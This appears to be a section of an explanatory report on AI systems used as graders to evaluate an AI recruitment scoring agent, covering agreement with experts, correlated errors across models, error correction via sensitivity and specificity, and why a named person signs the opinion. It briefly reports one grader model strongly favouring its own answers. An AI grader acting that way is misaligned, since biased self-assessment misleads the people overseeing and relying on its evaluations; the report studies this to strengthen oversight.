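The results differ by task and model. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about the same as the experts' scores did with one another (0.57). A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Astra did less well at judging whether an idea was sound, where the experts also agreed least.

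AI graders did worse when compared with doctors. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems, and three language models then made the same comparisons. The correlation between the models' rankings and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three gave −0.07. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by about 0.33. The graders generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best.

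Agreement with the average expert can also hide a legitimate disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI graders marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings. None of the AI graders reproduced the minority reading. Recruiters can disagree in the same way about whether five years of unpaid care work counts as experience, and a panel of AI graders might hide that dispute.

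### Shared errors in newer models

Most of Kohli's judges were from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern persisted in autumn 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. The graders applied written criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

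On all seven datasets with graded scales, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the three language models gave the same answer 96% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the other decision model, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. Switching to each company's more expensive model barely changed the result.

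Part of the overlap may come from the human ratings. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the AI grader the same instructions and examples as the human raters.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied recruitment by having 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They compared a sample of the ratings with their own labels. The models' deviations from those labels had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher for more accurate models. Any mistake in a human label raises this figure, because it makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

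Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. Kim and colleagues also explain that a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself, so it tends to overstate the accuracy of weaker models and understate that of stronger ones.

### Calibrating an AI grader

An evaluator can still use an AI grader if it measures the grader's errors and corrects for them. To measure them, it needs cases that people have labelled, from which it can calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it does not flag. The evaluator needs both figures, because a grader that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but can't distinguish faulty cases from sound ones.

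Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing:

true fault rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the scoring agent gives reasons that the CV doesn't support. The evaluator's AI grader reads 10,000 applications and flags 1,200, or 12%. Recruiters have labelled 400 other cases, which took them 20 hours at three minutes each.

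| Recruiters' label | Cases | Grader flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons unsupported | 100 | 80 | Sensitivity 80% |
| Reasons supported | 300 | 15 | Specificity 95% |

The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%, which means about 930 applications have unsupported reasons. The uncorrected figure of 12% was too high by more than a quarter. The relative error would be much larger for rarer faults. If only 1% of applications had the fault, this grader would flag nearly 6%.

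The corrected figure is also uncertain, mostly because so few cases were labelled. The method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% range of about 6% to 12% here, and grading another 100,000 applications would hardly narrow it.

If the recruiters had spent the same 20 hours on 400 applications drawn at random, the margin would have been just under 3 percentage points, slightly smaller than the AI grader's. The grader would be worth using if it had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, which would reduce its margin to about 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, and none was good enough to beat human labelling alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

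The labelled set may contain a different share of faults from the live applications, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That condition can fail. In *BenGER* (2026), an AI grader of German legal answers passed a test of whether it could replace an expert when people had written the answers, but failed when AI had written them. The recruitment evaluator should measure sensitivity and specificity separately for CVs that applicants polished with AI, and again whenever the grader's model changes.

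The evaluator also has to choose its labelled cases without looking at the grader's verdicts. If recruiters label only cases that the grader flagged, sensitivity will look perfect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels carry over into the grader's measured error rates, so the labelled cases need the same double reading as the accuracy test set.

### Three evaluators for the recruitment system

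The grades make it possible to compare evaluators that the vendor might otherwise all describe as independent.

| Evaluator | Control | Technology | Evidence | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's quality team, with a grader that copies the scoring agent's model and setup, reading ordinary logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A firm that the vendor hires, with another supplier's model and its own tools, reading signed logs with outside checkpoints | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
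| Recruiters whom an insurer appoints and pays, who take the original CVs from the employer's careers site and compare them with the vendor's ordinary logs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The quality team should start by moving its grader to another company's model and to the team's own tools. That would raise the team's technology grade to 2 and its overall grade to 1. The change takes little work because the team already exists and has the access it needs.

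The hired firm reaches 2 on every scale, the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. This threshold has no legal force. The firm's weak point is that the vendor pays it, so the contract terms discussed earlier still matter.

The insurer's recruiters have the best control and technology grades but a lower overall grade than the hired firm. They can judge the CVs for themselves, but for each applicant's score and what happened next, they depend on a log that the vendor can alter. If the vendor signs its records and places outside checkpoints from the start of the period, the recruiters' evidence and overall grades both rise to 2.

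The March 2028 incident shows why separate access to the data matters as much as a different model. A grader from any supplier that read only the extracted profiles would have missed the dropped parental leave, whereas the insurer's recruiters start from the original CVs.

### Who signs the opinion

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest findings at any grade, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it. The evidence on AI graders supports this rule, because even nine models that agree can all be wrong, and a person can ask for a different kind of check before accepting their verdict. When experts disagree about what counts as a fault, someone has to choose an interpretation and defend it to the vendor, an authority or a rejected applicant.

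A signature also makes someone answerable. An authority can question the signatory, a client can sue, and a professional body can withdraw a licence. None of these works against a language model, so if a firm blames an error on its grader, nobody is answerable for it.

The signatory can end up approving whatever the grader finds, like a recruiter who accepts every score. To prevent this, the signatory could personally review 50 applications blind, 25 that the grader flagged and 25 that it didn't. At three minutes each, that takes two and a half hours. The report should give the number of disagreements, along with the three grades, the scope of the evidence and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the signatory disagrees with the grader on 15 of the 50, the firm should withhold its opinion until it knows why.
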